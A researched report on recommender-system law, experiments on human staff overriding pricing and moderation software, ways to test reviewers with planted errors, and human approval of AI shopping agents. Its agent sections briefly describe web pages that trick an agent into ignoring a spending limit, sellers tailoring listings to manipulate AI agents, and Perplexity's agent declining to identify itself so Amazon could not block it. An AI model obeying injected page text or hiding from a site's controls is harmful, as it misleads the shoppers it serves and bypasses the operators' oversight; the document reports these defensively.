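A recommender system is software that decides which items a user sees and in what order. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their systems use and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them on the page where the ranking appears. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling.

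When Nadia switches profiling off, the store might show her its bestsellers instead of products like those she has viewed. Software would still rank the products, perhaps by price, ratings or the words she typed. Article 38 doesn't require platforms to turn profiling off by default, so a shopper who never looks for the switch keeps the personalized ranking.

Sellers have no opt-out, but the platform-to-business regulation entitles them to a description of the main ranking criteria, including whether they can pay for a better position. The platform doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. The bottle company might learn that delivery speed affects ranking, but not whether slow delivery caused its own fall from 5th place to 40th.

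China's rules on algorithmic recommendations have applied since March 2022 and aren't limited to very large platforms. A company that personalises recommendations must either offer an option that ignores the user's personal characteristics or provide a convenient way to turn the recommendations off, and it must stop them immediately when a user does so. Users can also choose or delete the labels used to target them. The same rules forbid unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits. Unlike Nadia, who gets only a notice, a shopper in China therefore has grounds to challenge the price itself.

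### Whether shoppers use the switch

Amazon's European customers see a consent prompt that is easy to confuse with the ranking switch. Under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law for large platforms, Amazon must ask before combining personal data from its store with data from its other services. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026) describes a choice between "Accept", "Decline" and "Customize", and a second prompt for advertising. If Nadia clicks "Decline", Amazon is no longer allowed to use what she watches on Prime Video to recommend products in the store, but her choice doesn't stop the store from using what she bought there. She might reasonably think she had turned off all personal recommendations when she had turned off only some of them.

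She can change her choice at any time in her account settings. If she does nothing, her refusal expires after 365 days and she sees the prompt again on her next visit. A shopper who has refused five times will probably find this yearly reminder less neutral than Amazon does, though it is only a small burden.

The law already requires Amazon to tell the Commission how many people refuse profiling when it gives them a choice. The template for its yearly description of profiling techniques calls for these statistics, as well as the number and effects of any automated decisions based on profiling. In the main text of the public version, however, Amazon (2026) gives no figures and refers readers to the annexes. An independent auditor gave a positive opinion on whether the description is complete and accurate, but this opinion does not cover whether an ordinary shopper can find the switch.

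A usage figure would be hard to interpret anyway. If 1% of shoppers switch profiling off, the other 99% may like personal recommendations, or they may not know the option exists. A regulator could find out by asking 500 ordinary shoppers to turn profiling off and recording how many succeed within two minutes. If 450 succeed, low use probably reflects what people want. If only 100 do, the switch is too well hidden for the usage figure to show much about what people want.

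The effects of turning profiling off are better documented. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2024), Sun, Yuan and colleagues removed personal data from the homepage recommendations of 555,800 randomly chosen Alibaba customers. Recommendations then concentrated on fewer products, and these customers clicked and bought much less than the others. Niche merchants suffered disproportionately. The experiment shows what a general ban might do, but people who choose to switch profiling off may react differently, since some want to buy less. The experiment also suggests that switching profiling off can hurt a small seller, whose unusual bottle may reach buyers only because software uses personal data to find people who like such things.

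The European Commission has started to check whether marketplaces offer the switch properly. In July 2024 it asked Amazon about its recommender systems and the options for opting out of profiling. Its proceedings against Temu, opened that October, and against SHEIN both cover how the platform explains its rankings and the option without profiling. AliExpress's binding commitments include more transparency about its recommendations. Temu was fined over illegal products, so the fine doesn't settle whether its switch is good enough. In Germany, the judgment that the Bavarian consumer group won in August 2026 also requires Amazon to be more open about how it recommends products.

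### Whether these decisions need individual review

One argument against having people review each decision is that there are too many. Amazon says that around 47,000 small and medium-sized German companies offered more than 750 million products through its stores in 2024. Spending ten seconds a day checking the price of each product would take about 260,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, without checking any search results. Each decision also matters too little to pay for a review. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time at €30 an hour costs €5, which is more than many shoppers would gain from a successful challenge. Shoppers who dislike a price can usually leave, an option that doesn't help a driver whose account Uber has closed.

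However, small overcharges add up. If a faulty program overcharges two million orders by €0.50 each, shoppers lose €1 million, but most would never notice and none has a good reason to spend ten minutes complaining. A right to individual review would hardly help them, because someone has to request the review first. Testing the whole system would work better. The platform's staff or a regulator could run the same searches from accounts with different histories and investigate any large price gaps.

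Sellers are in a different position, since thousands of small ranking decisions affect the same company. Suppose 3,000 shoppers a day see the steel bottle and 2% of them buy it. At €5.50 per bottle, the company earns €330 a day. If a change to the ranking software cuts the number of shoppers who see it to 300, the company earns €33. It would have lost the same amount if Amazon had removed the bottle on nine days out of ten, but each removal would have entitled it to receive reasons and file a complaint.

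A platform could offer these sellers a human review without having people check every ranking, for example by letting a seller request one whenever a product loses more than half its views within a week. If 1% of the 47,000 companies asked each week, a dozen reviewers could handle the requests at an hour each. Many of the sellers would learn only that a better or cheaper bottle had arrived, and the reviewer should leave those rankings alone. But if the software had filed a drinking bottle under laboratory equipment, a reviewer could correct the error that afternoon.

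## Experiments on people who may overrule software

A company can find out whether its staff improve on its software by letting them overrule it in some cases, blocking them in others and comparing the results. A car-parts chain and Zalando have both done this. Overrides reduced profit on average at the chain and made no clear difference at Zalando, but some kinds of override improved results at both. In an experiment on hiring and lending, people often disagreed with the software but still didn't remove its bias. So the number of overrides is a poor measure of whether human control works. A marketplace has to test its reviewers in other ways, for instance by planting known errors among their cases.

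### What happened when retailers blocked overrides

Sales records alone can't show whether overrides help, because managers choose which products to override. A manager usually marks down a coat because it isn't selling. If the coat then earns less than other coats, the discount may have been a mistake, or shoppers may just not like the coat. Blocking a random share of the overrides removes this doubt, because the blocked and unblocked products are then alike on average.

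In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged parts that particular stores should stop stocking, but its merchants, who manage the product range, could keep them. For each of 4,397 parts, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

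However, overrides raised profits on parts whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. In most robustness checks, an override gained about three times as much on a growing part as it lost on an older one, so older parts must have been much more common for overrides to lose money on average. The gain on growing parts is clear in every check, while the average loss is often only marginally distinguishable from chance. The pattern may arise because software has few past sales to learn from when a part is new, whereas a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which its brakes wear out. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

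*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two pricing experiments at Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. The experiments covered clothes that Zalando sells from its own stock, not the partner business that Deloitte audited. Each week the company's software forecasts demand for every product at 15 discount levels and picks a discount between 0% and 70% for each country. Category managers, who each follow a narrow field such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace this with a deeper discount. At the time, the managers' discounts covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

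A second group of managers has to approve these discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's business targets and don't consider individual prices. Although a person approves every override, nobody at this stage would notice if one pair of boots were far too cheap.

In the first experiment, Zalando blocked managers' discounts for 15 days on a random selection from 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, it included only the half of the discounts that it forecast to be worst for profit margin compared with the software's prices. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every discount in the treated group. The category managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not adjust their prices to it. Zalando also kept similar products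 in the same group, because a shopper who finds one pair of boots at full price may buy a similar discounted pair instead.

| Discounts that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: the worse-rated half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all discounts | −39% | −38% | −13%, not significant |
| Second experiment: the worse-rated half | −27% | −21% | +10%, not significant |
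| Second experiment: the better-rated half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The figures cover only products that managers wanted to discount. Blocking the better-rated discounts cost Zalando about a third of the profit on those products, so the managers were clearly adding value. Across the whole range, most of which no manager had touched, profit was 3.6% lower when every discount was blocked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

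The 237% gain is less impressive than it looks. Huelden and colleagues mention that, without blocking, half the products in the first experiment would have made a profit and half a loss. The worst-rated discounts were presumably the ones losing money, so the percentage is calculated from a small base. If the products would together have lost €100, blocking the discounts would have produced a profit of about €137 instead.

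The worse-rated half in the second experiment should resemble the products in the first, but its profit rose by only 10%. The paper attributes the lack of a significant effect to low statistical power. Low power can explain the uncertainty but not such a large difference from the first experiment, because the 95% confidence interval runs only from about −9% to +30%. The two percentages probably have very different bases, and the season and the countries also differed. The experiments give stronger evidence that the managers' discounts varied greatly in quality and that Zalando could partly predict which ones would fail.

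Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often mark down clothes to avoid being left with unsold stock when fashions change, and a dress that stays at full price in June may have to sell for much less in September. A short trial is also unlikely to include a rare disaster. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that automated pricing pushed to $23 million and the penny listings of 2014. A manager who loses a little profit in most weeks could still be worth keeping for the week when the software goes badly wrong, although a price floor would be a cheaper defence.

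### When a person has something to add

Overrides should help if the person knows something the software doesn't, finds out how earlier overrides turned out, and can tell good overrides from bad ones. The experiments support the first condition most. The merchants did best with new parts, which had little data. Zalando's category managers follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, which may be why their better discounts worked.

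The same managers also ignored differences in demand between countries. They set one discount for a product in every country, while the software could set a higher price where demand was stronger. A manager might correctly see that bright green jackets were going out of fashion in Germany, but then also cut the price in Italy, where people were still buying them.

People can also overestimate what they know. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner studied hotel managers who received price recommendations from software. Huelden and colleagues summarise the study as finding that managers who had private information, or thought they did, did not necessarily set better prices than the software recommended. This is weaker evidence than the retail experiments because the study used records of ordinary business, not a random block. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca link managers' departures from recommended markdowns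 at the fashion chain Zara to a lack of trust and a preference for the status quo, neither of which requires knowledge of the product.

Software at Alibaba's warehouses told workers which box to use and in what order to pack the items, but workers did something else for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of deviation. In "information deviations", the worker has a better solution than the software, for example because they can see that a stiff coat won't fold. In "complexity deviations", the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly. For example, a worker who could fit everything into the small box with five minutes of rearranging may take a larger one to save time. Overall, the deviations increased packing time.

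Alibaba still let workers choose larger boxes, but it used software to predict which packages they were likely to move to one and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised test, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of these packages, compared with 29.5% under the old software, and packing them took 4.5% less time on average. A summary from the business school of Van Mieghem, one of the four researchers, gives slightly different rates, 24.5% and 30.1%, and reports that the test covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018.

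All the workers could still choose another box, so the test doesn't show what would have happened if they couldn't. It does suggest that a marketplace could use overrides to correct its software. If reviewers keep rejecting the software's matches between water bottles and one registered design, the company can correct the software so that later sellers don't have their listings removed. But it should first check that the reviewers are right, or it will build their mistakes into the software.

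There is much less evidence about feedback. None of the retail experiments varied how much staff learned about the results of their overrides. The feedback people get at work can mislead them because it shows only the result of the decision they made, not what would have happened otherwise. A category manager who takes 40% off a dress and sees it sell out may count this as a success, although selling fewer at 20% off might have earned more.

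Marketplace reviewers have a similar problem, which probably pushes them towards removing too much. A brand owner is likely to complain if a reviewer puts a counterfeit back on sale, but if the reviewer approves the removal of a lawful item, the seller may give up without appealing, and the reviewer never learns of the mistake. After a year of this, even a conscientious reviewer could believe that the software hardly ever flags lawful items.

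Telling good overrides from bad ones is also difficult, and at Zalando the forecasts did this for discounts rather than the managers. Huelden and colleagues propose using these forecasts to block the overrides most likely to fail. This makes sense for prices, because the company can check the forecasts against profits. It would be a bad rule for seller suspensions if the same software assessed both the seller and the reviewer's objection. A program that gives a 94% probability that a bottle is a copy will also predict that clearing its seller is a mistake, and it will give that prediction the highest probability in the cases where the seller most needs a person to overrule it.

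### Reviewing decisions about people

Unlike a wrong discount, which costs the retailer money, a biased decision mostly hurts somebody else. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people prevent such bias. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

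The applicants were real people who had already added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The professionals from human resources earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at the sums, and those from banking earned more if the applicant had paid back more. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

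The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people had their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, which limits how much a fair recommendation can help when people can overrule it.

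In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the AI system's advice in 55% of cases. An early account by EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, says that they "largely ignored AI advice". The two descriptions are compatible, because a person who tossed a coin to choose between two applicants would agree with the system half the time. People went against the advice in nearly half the choices, but they didn't single out the discriminatory recommendations.

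The experiment was a hard test of oversight in some respects. The professionals saw the same facts about the applicants as the generic system, so they had no extra information to contribute. Their pay rewarded performance, and the generic system was more accurate in the researchers' checks (about 92% compared with 85%), so they could earn more by following it. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank should therefore not assume that its staff will give up bonus money to stop discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

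Later work found that people copied biased software more readily. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a laboratory experiment at the University of Washington in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a quick sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious preferences. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through a month of routine reviews. If it wore off, a platform would have to repeat the test regularly.

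Other experiments looked for automation bias in simpler tasks. Walter (2023) cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Both accounts may describe the same experiment. But the magazine article also reports that child welfare experts in Britain corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice and that drivers have taken over from autonomous cars that were getting into danger.

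A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone helps to reconcile these results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But when the person alone was better than the AI, the combination did better than either. This fits the car-parts experiment, in which merchants helped where the software had little information.

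Walter recommends relying on human oversight only where somebody has shown that it prevents harm in the case at hand. This is a good rule to apply to a company that wants to justify deploying poor software by adding a human reviewer, but it would be too strict as a condition for hearing a seller's complaint. A reviewer who is no better than the software at judging photographs can still read an invoice that the software never received. The experiments above mostly gave people no information that the software lacked.

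The evidence also comes from a limited range of workplaces, and none of these experiments involved marketplace moderators or staff who decide appeals. Du and colleagues' study of seller appeals comes closest. The effect sizes are also getting old. Alibaba's test dates from 2018 and the Joint Research Centre's from 2023, and software has improved a great deal since then. If it now makes fewer mistakes, each override is more likely to be wrong, and reviewers may find it harder to stay alert for the remaining errors. A company that relies on old results could easily overestimate or underestimate how useful its reviewers are.

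### Two marketplaces with the same override rate

A reviewer who rarely overrides the software may be supervising a very good program or may have stopped paying attention. Zalando's managers set about 7% of prices themselves, and Alibaba's packers changed 5.8% of packages. The rates are similar, but the packers' changes added time on average, while the better half of the managers' discounts made money. In the hiring and lending experiment, people didn't follow the advice in about 45% of choices, but this didn't stop the discrimination.

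Planted errors can help show whether reviewers accept a program's decisions because the program is good or because they aren't paying attention. The marketplace mixes cases with a known answer into the reviewers' normal work and counts how many they get right. Airport security does the same with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose two marketplaces each have people approve listing removals before they take effect. At both, the software proposes 10,000 removals a month and the reviewers reject 200, an override rate of 2%. Each marketplace then adds 100 false accusations against listings it has already verified with the manufacturer. The reviewers can't tell these cases from the others, and the marketplace intercepts their decisions on them so that none of the verified listings comes down.

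| | First marketplace | Second marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Planted errors caught | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Estimated wrong proposals | About 210 | About 1,000 |
| Wrong removals that go ahead | About 10 | About 800 |

Each estimate is the number of overrides divided by the share of planted errors that the reviewers caught. If the second marketplace's reviewers catch one error in five and found 200, there were probably about 1,000. The two marketplaces have the same override rate, but the first has good software and attentive reviewers, while the second has worse software and 800 of its honest sellers lose their listings each month.

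The second estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 29%, which would mean roughly 700 to 1,500 wrong proposals. Even the low end is more than three times the first marketplace's figure, so the test is precise enough to show which marketplace has more wrong proposals.

The calculation also assumes that every override was right. To check this, the marketplace can plant listings it knows to be counterfeit. Suppose the second marketplace's reviewers wrongly clear 10 out of 1,000 of these, or 1%. About 95 of their 200 overrides would then be mistakes that put fakes back on sale. The other 105 would be correct. Since reviewers catch only a fifth of the software's errors, the estimate would fall from 1,000 errors to about 525. A 1% error rate among reviewers changes the estimate this much because the software's correct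 removals far outnumber its wrong ones.

The planted cases have to be as difficult as real ones. If a garden chair is flagged as a copy of a water bottle, every reviewer will catch the error and the test will overstate their ability. Old cases that took an appeal and a supplier's confirmation to resolve would be better, though they lean towards errors that somebody eventually noticed. The planted cases should also be few, because a reviewer who finds a mistake in every tenth test case will check the next thousand files more carefully than he would in ordinary work.

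Reviewers should know that the marketplace runs such tests, even if they can't know which cases are planted. Otherwise the first person to discover a planted case may reasonably feel tricked. Tying bonuses to the results would be unwise because staff might reject every doubtful removal to avoid missing a planted one, and real counterfeits would go back on sale.

### Hiding the software's answer

Planted errors show how many mistakes a reviewer misses, but not why. A blind second review can test whether the software's score causes these misses. A second reviewer gets the same listing, complaint and documents, but sees neither the score nor the first reviewer's decision. If reviewers who saw the score approve 98% of proposed removals and blind reviewers would remove only 90% of the same listings, the difference suggests that the score is influencing reviewers' decisions.

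A disagreement between the blind reviewers and the others doesn't show who is right. The blind reviewers may have caught errors that the others missed, or they may have been fooled by good counterfeits that the software correctly flagged. Somebody has to settle these cases, ideally with evidence that neither group had, such as a test purchase or a call to the manufacturer. If 400 cases produce 32 disagreements and each takes two hours to settle, that is 64 hours of work, which is manageable for a large marketplace.

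An ordinary appeal is not blind in this sense. If the second reviewers in Du and colleagues' study knew about the first rejection, they may have hesitated to contradict a colleague, and a fresh review might have reinstated more than 35% of the sellers. But if a marketplace uses blind review for all decisions, reviewers may miss counterfeits that a good program's score would have helped them catch. A reasonable compromise is to have the reviewer record a first opinion before seeing the score.

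Random assignment can show whether the review changes anything for sellers and buyers. A marketplace could send a random half of the proposed removals to a reviewer, let the other half go ahead automatically, and have specialists recheck a sample of both. If 5% of removals are wrong in the automatic half and 4.9% in the reviewed half, the reviewers are preventing very few mistakes. A court might call such a review symbolic, as a court in Amsterdam did with Uber's, but the marketplace would already know about the problem and could fix it. If only 1% of removals in the reviewed half are wrong, the marketplace also has to count the counterfeits that its reviewers let through.

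The law limits what a marketplace can randomise. A European platform can't leave half its complaints to software, and Article 22 of the GDPR may stop it from suspending sole traders without human involvement. The platform can still randomise the kind of human review. Some complaints could go to reviewers who have ten minutes per case, and others to reviewers who have thirty minutes and permission to phone the supplier. Every complainant would get an answer from a person, and the marketplace would learn whether the longer reviews correct more mistakes.

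Many platforms could start even more cheaply by comparing how often their reviewers override the software. If cases are already assigned at random, each reviewer should receive a similar mix of honest and dishonest sellers. When one reviewer overrides the software in 1% of cases and a colleague does so in 9%, over thousands of cases, the difference must come from the reviewers. At least one of them is making many mistakes, and a seller's chances depend on which reviewer gets the case. Rechecking a few hundred cases from each would show whose decisions are more accurate.

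Marketplaces may prefer to concentrate such checks where they expect trouble. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people who oversaw AI grading preferred focusing on borderline answers and the system's known weaknesses to checking everything. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it can miss confident errors, such as a wrong match with a score of 99%, and weaknesses nobody has found yet. Some of the rechecked cases should therefore be chosen at random, including from those in which the software was most confident.

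## Shopping agents: human approval before a purchase

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches, compares and buys on a shopper's behalf. A seller blocked by Amazon or a shopper refused credit by a lender has to ask someone at the company that runs the software to change the decision. A shopping agent works for the shopper, who can overrule it before it buys anything. This helps little if the shopper can't recognise a bad choice. In a 2026 simulation, letting shoppers overrule half of an agent's choices cut the harm caused by manipulated rankings and listings from 37.1% to 15.1%. However, this result depends on the assumption that shoppers who overrule the agent always pick the best product. Shoppers who picked at random would have done worse than if they had accepted the agent's choices.

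### From request to payment

Suppose Nadia asks an agent for a quiet vacuum cleaner under €250. The agent turns her request into search terms, opens product pages, compares them, puts one model in the basket, enters her address and pays. If it misunderstands her request at the start, the later steps may not correct the mistake. For example, if the agent treats "quiet" as a preference rather than a requirement, it may buy a loud model even though it finds a good price and enters the right address.

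Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a US appeals court opinion, the Assistant shops on Amazon by taking screenshots of the browser and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Perplexity as saying that if the user is logged in to Amazon, the Assistant "quickly finds and purchases the item for you". Perplexity's description does not include a pause for the user's approval, though the product may still have one.

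Nadia could step in at several points, and each catches different mistakes.

| Control | When it works | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Before the agent starts | A €900 vacuum cleaner | A bad one for €240 |
| Approved sellers | Before the agent starts | An unknown shop that never delivers | A poor product from a well-known shop |
| Confirmation of the final basket | Just before payment | The wrong model or two units, if she notices | A better product that the agent passed over |
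| Cancellation | Before dispatch | A mistake she spots on the receipt | An order that ships within minutes |
| Return and refund | After delivery | A noise she can hear only at home | Goods she can't send back |

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) recommends that separate software enforce an agent's limits, so that nobody has to rely on the agent to obey them. For Nadia, this means her bank or payment provider should refuse any charge above €250. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread it, or a dishonest web page may trick it into ignoring the limit. A seller's price floor has the same weakness if only the repricing program enforces it.

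### A record of what the shopper approved

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. It records the shopper's authorisation in digitally signed documents called mandates. When the shopper is present for the purchase, the shop commits to an exact basket and price, and the shopper approves them by signing on their own device. A separate payment mandate can show the card network and the shopper's bank that an agent was involved and whether the shopper was present. If the wrong item arrives, the shopper can compare it with the basket they signed.

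Nadia may also want the agent to wait for a sale and buy while she is asleep. She then signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent can buy once the conditions are met. She is no longer what Baum and Laux call a gate, because she has approved a rule and the agent doesn't wait for her to approve the purchase itself. She may first learn of the purchase from the receipt.

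The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the same month, limits what an agent can do with a shopper's card. The shopper confirms the order, and the shop receives a payment token that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. An agent that needs this confirmation has to wait if the shopper is away, and the sale may end before she responds.

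A signature proves that somebody used Nadia's device to approve a basket or a rule, but not that she read what was approved. It also can't settle what a vague instruction means. If she signs an intent mandate for a quiet vacuum cleaner under €250 and the agent buys an 80-decibel model for €249, the record shows that the agent respected the price limit, but not whether 80 decibels counts as quiet. A limit of 70 decibels would be much easier to enforce, but a shopper who has to write ten such conditions may decide to choose the vacuum cleaner herself.

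Some agents use the shopper's existing store account, which makes her login details valuable. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use it without seeing their passwords or payment methods. This may stop a password from leaking, but it doesn't limit what Muse can buy once logged in.

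### Whether shoppers read the prompt

The case against frequent approval prompts is that people get used to them. If an agent picks the wrong item in one purchase out of 50, a shopper who makes three purchases a week will see a mistake about once every four months. In between, she will click "approve" about 49 times and learn that nothing bad happens. Security researchers call this habituation and have documented it with browser warnings, which people read less carefully the more often they see them.

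The experiments on human reviewers mostly involved staff whose employer would bear the loss. Shoppers may behave differently because they are spending their own money, which gives them a reason to check at least the total. But they can still miss a wrong item when the total looks familiar, especially in a weekly grocery order with 40 products.

Tests of shopping agents have measured what the software chooses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites the ACES benchmark, in which Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of a listing 77% of the time. In another study, the Magentic Marketplace, responding first gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. Newer models have replaced the ones in ACES, so the exact figures may be out of date. Neither result shows whether a person would have noticed the poor choice. A basket that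 displays only the chosen product would make that difficult, because the shopper may never have seen the page listing the better one.

An agent company could test whether frequent approval prompts make shoppers miss mistakes. It could recruit 600 shoppers, ask half to approve every step and half to approve only the final basket, then plant a wrong item in each basket and block the payment. If 60% of those who saw one prompt noticed the item, but only 35% of those who saw many did, the extra prompts would be doing harm. The company could also add the two best alternatives to the confirmation page for a random half of each group. This would show whether shoppers miss mistakes because they are tired of prompts or because they have nothing to compare the product with.

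Until someone has such results, it seems sensible for agents to ask for approval less often and at better moments. An agent could reorder the usual dishwasher tablets without asking, but ask Nadia first if the seller is new, the price is unusually high or she can't return the item. The risk is that it will miss a mistake that looks routine, such as ordering the usual tablets in a pack a tenth of the usual size.

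### What an override is worth

Affonso's simulation models a platform and sellers that learn to exploit an agent's weaknesses. Six sellers offer products of different quality. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' bids for a better position. It can also award badges and display decoys, products that make another one look better. Sellers choose how much to bid and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to AI readers. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating, and Affonso averages the results of 100 runs.

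The agent gives each product a score:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

The agent's chance of picking a product is proportional to *e* raised to that score. The bias term includes 1.30 points for being at the top of the list, so a product there is about 3.7 times as likely to be chosen as an identical one in fourth place. The quality gap between the best and worst products adds only about 0.1 points, which makes the best one roughly 11% more likely to be chosen than the worst at the same price. By assumption, position affects this agent's choices far more than quality does.

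Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. It averages 0.303 in a fair market, where the platform ranks by quality and sellers don't manipulate their descriptions. It falls 37.1%, to 0.191, when the platform and sellers both learn to exploit the agent. The loss is 27.0% when only the platform learns. When only sellers learn, shoppers are 9.6% better off, because good sellers earn higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions. Whether sellers' manipulation hurts shoppers therefore depends largely on how the platform ranks products.

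Affonso models human oversight as a fixed chance that the shopper ignores the agent and buys the highest-quality product. Reported harm falls to 29.7% when that chance is 20% and to 15.1% when it is 50%. Affonso concludes that relying mainly on human approval is not enough, particularly since shoppers may realistically override only 10% to 20% of recommendations.

The result depends on the shopper knowing which product is best. In Affonso's list of sellers, the best product gives a surplus of 0.41, while the average across all six is about 0.14. The two worst products cost more than they are worth. The last two columns below use these values to estimate the average surplus when shoppers who override the agent know the best product and when they pick at random. Both estimates assume that the exploited agent still yields a surplus of 0.191 whenever the shopper follows it.

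| Chance of an override | Harm reported by Affonso | Surplus if shoppers pick the best | Surplus if shoppers pick at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.1% | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 20% | 29.7% | 0.235 | 0.180 |
| 50% | 15.1% | 0.301 | 0.164 |

If shoppers pick at random when they override the agent, more overrides make them worse off. A shopper who always bought the cheapest product would do worse still, with a surplus of −0.12 in this market. But real shoppers read reviews and know what they need, so random choice is too pessimistic an assumption. They would do as well as the exploited agent if they identified the best product about one time in five and chose at random the rest of the time.

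The third column also shows that the 15.1% figure is easy to misread. Shoppers with a 50% chance of an override have an estimated surplus of 0.301, almost the same as in the fair market without overrides. They therefore recover nearly all of the original loss, under the model's generous assumption that an override gets them the best product. Affonso's percentages seem to compare the exploited market with a fair one in which shoppers override just as often and so also get the best product half the time. That fair market would average about 0.357, which makes the gap 15.7%, close to the reported figure.

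Overrides in the simulation also happen at random, whether the agent chose well or badly. A real shopper is more likely to object to a basket that looks wrong. When the platform ranks by bids, the worst seller wins 18.6% of sales. If shoppers caught exactly those purchases and bought the best product instead, the average surplus would rise from 0.191 to about 0.29. This gain is more than twice what the same number of random overrides would produce. If shoppers cancelled those purchases and bought nothing, the surplus would rise to only about 0.21. A confirmation page that offers a good alternative could therefore be much more useful than one with only a "cancel" button.

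The 37.1% figure is for a platform that earns money only from bids. Many marketplaces charge commission, and when Affonso adds a 15% commission, the harm falls to 10.0%. Giving quality four times as much weight in the agent's choices reduces the harm to 10.6%, and with an unbiased agent it disappears. These results support Affonso's view that fixing the agent works better than asking people to check it, but shoppers with a better agent still need stores to allow it access.

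### Who may let the agent in

A customer can give an agent permission to use their Amazon account, but Amazon says it must also agree. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent in October, accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued Perplexity the following month.

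The practical dispute was about a line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon could use it to detect that a shopper had switched on an AI agent, and then block that agent. Perplexity chose not to use it. A store can't protect itself from a faulty agent it can't detect, but a store that sells a competing agent may block one that identifies itself. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

In March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports the judge's finding that an agent may break state and federal law by entering a user's account on a site that prohibits such access, even with the user's permission. An appeals court suspended the ban during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes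 the appeal decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Amazon argued that Perplexity did so because Perplexity's servers instructed the Assistant. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the user accessed the store, using the Assistant as a tool, because Amazon's pages went to the user's computer and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity, which Congress probably did not intend.

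The court also found only weak evidence that Amazon would suffer serious harm. Amazon had submitted statements that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. The tests of agents' choices suggest that this is a real risk for shoppers, but the judges were not sure that customers would blame Amazon for the mistakes of an agent they had chosen to use.

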